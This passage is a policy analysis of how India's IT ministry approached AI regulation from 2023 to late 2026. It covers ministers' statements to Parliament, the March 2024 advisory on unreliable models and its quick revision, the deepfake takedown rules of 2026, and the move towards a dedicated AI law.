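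He had also taken this line before the April answer. Millennium Post (2023) reported that on 3 April, in a reply about deepfakes, he told the Rajya Sabha that existing rules already bound the platforms. So Vaishnaw's statement two days later can hardly have meant that AI was outside the law. Chandrasekhar's written answers from 2023 show no U-turn. In them, he kept telling members that the existing rules applied and never announced new ones on AI.

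The most direct question came from Harbhajan Singh, the former cricketer, in the Rajya Sabha on 2 February 2024. He asked whether there was any proposal to regulate AI and deepfakes and, if not, why not. The reply, in MeitY's *Regulating AI and Deepfakes* (2024), is about three pages long but doesn't answer yes or no. It says that MeitY takes views on "the need to introduce fresh legislation". Chandrasekhar had used the same words on 24 March 2023, before Vaishnaw's April answer, so they don't show that the ministry had softened its position since then. The rest of the reply describes the duties that platforms already had under the IT Rules.

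In another reply that day, MeitY's *Misuse of Advance Technologies* (2024), he said that the government's policies were "all aimed at providing guardrails". MeitY's *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024) gave much the same text to Lok Sabha members who asked about deepfakes on 7 February. In Mumbai he had spoken of guardrails that a new act would create, but in these answers the guardrails were rules already in force. This brought Chandrasekhar closer to Vaishnaw's position of the previous April than he had been in June.

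None of these members mentioned the April answer, and no MP or journalist is known to have asked Chandrasekhar to reconcile it with his own plans. The reconciliation is therefore inferred from his later statements, mainly those of May and July 2023. The March slides suggest that he already held the same view when Vaishnaw answered, but there is no record of him using it to explain Vaishnaw's answer.

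## What became of the user-harm approach, late 2023 to December 2026

Chandrasekhar's written answers to Parliament relied on existing law, but his speeches became stricter. Storyboard18 quotes him as saying "We must move away from light touch regulation" at the Global AI Conclave in Bengaluru, held soon after European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. He wanted platforms to be legally accountable for safety, and added that the "self-regulation train" had left the station months or even years before. Eight months earlier, his ministry had left the approval of online games to self-regulatory bodies.

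Chandrasekhar still supported AI, which he called the greatest invention of our time. He said he had told the British government's November summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that governments were overcorrecting and creating a narrative that demonised the technology. He argued for global rules because crime and abuse had spread on social media even in countries with good laws. He had rejected Sam Altman's idea of a single global regulator in May, but countries can follow common rules without one.

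In February 2024, Chandrasekhar set another date for the plan. He told the leadership summit of Nasscom, the trade body for India's software industry, that a draft regulatory framework for AI would be ready in June or July. He had said earlier that the government would set out principles and a comprehensive list of harms and crimes, which would have supplied the definition of harm missing since 2023. He had also said that the government would not regulate AI at specific points in its development, but would give platforms guidelines on bias and misuse during training. Because training is a specific point in development, the line between regulating AI and regulating its harms remained as unclear as before.

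### The advisory of 1 March 2024

MeitY acted before the framework was ready. *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), an advisory from the ministry's cyber law group dated 1 March, told all intermediaries and platforms to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering Indian users any AI model that was "under-testing" or "unreliable". In 2023, Chandrasekhar had spoken of quality tests and no-go areas, but not of needing the government's permission first.

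The permission clause got most of the attention, but platforms also had to ensure that their AI did not let users post unlawful content, and that their systems did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. They had to label the output of unreliable models as possibly wrong, perhaps with a pop-up. If their software could produce a deepfake or misinformation, the ministry advised them to embed a permanent identifier that could be used to trace the software or the person who first made the content. The ministry wanted platforms to comply immediately and report within 15 days, and it warned of prosecution under the IT Act and criminal law.

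The advisory partly continued a campaign against deepfakes. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, traces it to November 2023, when the government told the largest social networks to remove a deepfake within 24 hours of a complaint from the person affected. A more general reminder of the IT Rules followed in December.

But the advisory also came soon after Google's chatbot Gemini had answered the question "Is Modi a fascist?" Chandrasekhar had called the answer a direct violation of the IT Rules and of criminal law. The Wire (2024) argued that the episode had completely changed the government's mood on AI. If it did prompt the permission clause, the ministry was reacting to an insult to the prime minister, which is hard to describe as user harm. There may also have been a more routine cause. *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement*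 (2024), by the law firm AZB & Partners, cites media reports that the recommendations came out of the ministry's continuing work on the Digital India Act.

### How the ministers described its scope

Start-ups protested at once, and some told the press that the advisory would put small companies out of business and leave the market to large ones that could afford the testing and paperwork. On 4 March Chandrasekhar replied on X that seeking permission was "only for large platforms and will not apply to startups", the Deccan Herald reported. He did not define either term, and the advisory itself did not exempt small or new companies.

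The exemption addressed the complaint about cost, but it fits badly with a concern for harm. A deepfake app from a company with six employees can ruin someone's life as easily as one from Google, and a small company is probably less likely to have tested its product.

Vaishnaw told reporters that the advisory would apply to social media and not to platforms working in healthcare or agriculture. He also said it was advice to "test your model before launching" and not a regulatory framework. These exemptions depended on what the AI was used for, a distinction Chandrasekhar had told IANS the government would not make. They are also odd, since an untested medical chatbot could do more damage than an untested one on a social network.

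Chandrasekhar defended the permission clause by appealing to harm. He called the process an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers could otherwise sue. In a second post, which Sinha describes as sounding annoyed, he argued that a company releasing a "lab level" system to the public could be liable if the system caused harm or enabled unlawful content. Asking permission first, he said, would protect the company.

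Sinha found two problems with this. No provision of the law clearly let the ministry offer such protection, and if the protection was real, it was unclear why start-ups should go without it. A third problem is that if official permission did shield a company from lawsuits, anyone injured by its product would be worse off than if the ministry had never been involved.

### Whether it fitted a policy of acting on harm

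Most of the advisory fits the user-harm approach, at least on the broader reading, in which the government writes rules in advance against harms it expects. Deepfakes, discrimination and election interference are all recognisable harms, and a warning label is a mild response to a chatbot that makes things up.

The permission clause doesn't fit the user-harm approach, because it applied to a model for being unreliable, whether or not the model had hurt anyone or was likely to. Neither MeitY nor any Indian law defined "unreliable", and Sinha points out that the scientific literature has no accepted meaning for it or for "undertested". Every large language model then on the market sometimes gave false answers, so on a literal reading a company needed the government's permission to release any of them. That is licensing, which is close to the opposite of letting companies release what they like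 and holding them responsible for the harm.

The legal basis was also weak. Sinha notes that an advisory has no statutory force and can only explain existing duties, and this one cited no power to demand approval. The IT Rules it relied on were also being challenged, with 17 petitions pending in Indian courts.

MeitY backed down within two weeks. On 15 March it replaced the text with a version that did not require companies to get permission or submit a status report. The new clause, quoted by Inc42, let a company offer an unreliable model, or a "further development" of one, once it had labelled the output as possibly wrong. The new version kept the clauses on discrimination, elections and deepfakes.

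The second version was stricter in some respects. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, finds that platforms now had to keep out content that was unlawful under any Indian law, where the first version had mentioned only the IT Act and its rules. The identifier on a deepfake also had to reveal anyone who had altered it, as well as its first creator. JSA still could not tell what "unreliable" meant. It was also puzzled by the suggested "consent popup", because a consent popup asks for a user's agreement and the ministry only wanted to give a warning.

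The first advisory was addressed to everyone, and only the ministers' remarks had narrowed it to large platforms. AZB & Partners observe that MeitY wrote none of those remarks into the revision. JSA, which takes the first advisory to have covered only large platforms, also lists the revision's coverage of all platforms as a change. In practice, the ministry sent the revision to eight large social media companies "for now", according to Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024).

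On 1 March, the maker of an app that turns photographs into videos apparently needed the government's permission to release it, unless the company counted as a start-up. By 15 March it could release the app with a warning and a watermark. Even these were voluntary, since AZB & Partners concluded that the revised advisory was not binding and Vaishnaw had told the press the same. The advisory's clause against "bias or discrimination" was the nearest thing yet to a general rule on the subject, but a borrower wrongly refused a loan could not enforce it. It is also doubtful whether a bank's lending software would count as a platform.

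Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the reversal as evidence that the government could adapt quickly. That is partly fair, since two weeks is fast for any ministry. But the start-ups' objections were predictable, and MeitY could have heard them by publishing a draft first, as it normally does with a bill. Sinha compared the episode to a draft encryption policy that the government published in 2015 and withdrew within a month.

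### Chandrasekhar's departure and the missing Act

Chandrasekhar stood for the Lok Sabha in Thiruvananthapuram in the spring 2024 general election and lost. He left the government that June, when Modi formed a new one, and in 2025 he became head of the BJP in Kerala. Vaishnaw kept the ministry, and Jitin Prasada took over as Minister of State.

The framework Chandrasekhar had promised for June or July was due just after he left. AZB & Partners had also expected consultation on the Digital India Act to begin in July, but MeitY seems never to have published a draft. Ministers did not mention the Act when they answered questions in Parliament about regulating AI on 24 July, 31 July and 6 December 2024, although one member had asked directly about a law. When the ministry's top official raised the idea of an AI law in 2026, he said the conversation had only just begun.

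In January 2024, MeitY indicated that if the Act took longer than expected, the ministry might instead amend the part of the IT Rules that lists what platforms must do to keep their safe harbour. Such amendments became its main way of regulating AI over the next two years.

### What Vaishnaw's ministry kept

Prasada's first answer was to S. Jothimani, who had asked whether the government planned a regulatory framework for generative AI, would study the effect on privacy, and would require large language models to be open to scrutiny. In MeitY's *Harms of Generative Artificail Intelligence* (2024), he said the government recognised the need for guardrails, then described the IT Rules and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. He did not respond to the questions about a privacy study or scrutiny of models. He also did not say that the data protection act, which Parliament had passed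 a year earlier, was not yet in force.

A week later he added that the government had set up an advisory group to write a regulatory framework for AI in India. The group's mandate included guardrails to protect "common citizens against the possible misuse and user harms", according to MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The government was still using Chandrasekhar's language of user harm after he had left office. The new wording improves on his in one way, because it covers citizens and not only users, and so would include the woman in a colleague's fake video. But it gave her no rights, because it was only a committee's mandate.

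That December, Rajeev Shukla asked Vaishnaw whether the government was planning a law to regulate the use of AI and, if not, why not. The reply, printed in MeitY's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), opens with the old slogan "AI for All" and soon turns to India's place in international rankings of AI skills. Vaishnaw then listed hallucination, bias, misinformation and deepfakes as challenges, and pointed to the same rules and the same data protection act. He said that the government's Principal Scientific Adviser chaired the advisory group, and that a separate committee was looking at deepfakes. He did not say whether a law was planned, although in April 2023 he had clearly denied it.

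By October 2025 the head of IndiaAI was saying that India regulated only the harm done by AI. This was nearly Chandrasekhar's 2023 position, now presented as existing practice. The claim was fair to the extent that India's binding rules dealt mostly with unlawful content and nobody needed a licence to release a model.

The ministry released its India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. They consist of seven principles, one of which favours innovation over restraint, and recommendations in six areas of governance. Like NITI Aayog's earlier papers, they are not binding. One useful proposal was a national database of AI incidents, which would let the government find out what harm AI was doing in India. Anurag Mehra had recommended a catalogue of specific harms in 2023, and a policy of acting on harm can hardly work without one.

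On 19 December the government told the Rajya Sabha that it could rely on existing laws and each industry's regulators, and that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. The borrower therefore had to wait for the Reserve Bank to act. By saying "at that stage", the government left itself free to change its mind. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that the government called the guidelines risk-based and named bias, unfair results and exclusion among the possible harms.

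### The February 2026 rules

MeitY took its strongest measure against deepfakes in February 2026, when it amended the IT Rules. Platforms must now remove AI-generated content within three hours if a court or a competent authority flags it, as reported in The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The previous limit was 36 hours. The amendments also require labels on synthetic audio and video, which MeitY had only recommended in March 2024.

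These rules are the user-harm approach at its most practical. They leave AI development alone and address a particular injury through the platform that spreads it. The woman in the fake video might now see it taken down the same day, but her colleagues could still watch it during the three hours allowed for removal, which begin only after an authority or a court has acted. With so little time to decide whether an order is sound, a platform will usually obey it, and some of what it removes will be satire or legitimate criticism.

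### The turn towards a law

Six months after the government had told the Rajya Sabha that no single AI law was needed, Vaishnaw told PTI that India needed one. S. Krishnan, the secretary of Vaishnaw's ministry, was more tentative. He said on 3 July 2026 that existing law had been adequate for the first problems, such as deepfakes and effects on labour, because the ministry could make new rules under it. But "we may need to make a new law", he added, according to Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*. He gave no timetable. He presented this as consistent with the past, since he and Vaishnaw had always said they would look at regulation when the time was right.

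At the same event Krishnan mentioned that the government had asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps from their stores after people used them to switch off battery-powered vehicles remotely. Videos of stranded e-rickshaws had spread online. The case had little to do with AI, but it bears on Chandrasekhar's threat to exclude harmful platforms, because it suggests the government could get a harmful app removed from the main app stores without a Digital India Act.

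On 8 October, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month that "will form the basis for the regulations on AI" (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). In describing the paper, he put safety first. He also listed user harm, cybersecurity, psychological disorders, retraining for workers and deepfakes, which he called a nuisance that could cause huge problems.

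Much of this resembled Chandrasekhar's approach. Vaishnaw said that industry had to take "the primary responsibility", much as Chandrasekhar had said of online platforms in 2023. He also repeated that law alone could not regulate AI and that India needed a "techno-legal" approach, roughly one in which technical tools do part of the regulating. As in April 2023, the minister combined regulation with industrial policy. The New Indian Express reported that the government wanted 10,000 more AI processors, starting with a tender for 5,000.

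But user harm was now one item on a list, whereas in 2023 it had been the test for whether to regulate AI at all. Retraining workers is a response to job losses, which the 2023 approach mostly left out. Cybersecurity may also go beyond user harm, since an attack on a bank or a power grid can hurt people who have never used the AI behind it.

Vaishnaw went further on 23 October at the NDTV World Summit in Delhi, saying that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" and that India should now have a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). Under a policy of acting only on harm, the government would respond to injuries, or at least to specific ones it could foresee, so it would not need such a threshold. Vaishnaw argued from the general level of risk, which is closer to European thinking. He also urged the countries with the most advanced AI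 industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology, a narrower version of the global framework that Chandrasekhar had wanted.

EconoTimes called his remarks a change in the government's stated position and said he had not explained what prompted it. But the change was already under way by the summer, and in July Krishnan had at least pointed to new threats. Vaishnaw named banking, finance and insurance among the industries adopting AI fastest, but he proposed no duties for them, so it was still unclear what the law might offer borrowers.

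By then the paper promised within a month was instead promised in the "coming weeks". The original deadline passed in early November. On 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry had delayed the paper because of developments in the most advanced models, amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption.

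The excuse is reasonable for a month or two, since officials who drafted questions in October might well want to rewrite them after a run of new models. It would be a poor reason for a long delay, because AI is likely to keep changing quickly and a consultation paper commits the government to very little. MeitY can ask the public what a law should cover without knowing what next year's models will do. Chandrasekhar missed at least four dates for a draft of the Digital India Act, so a new date from the ministry is weak evidence that a paper is about to appear.
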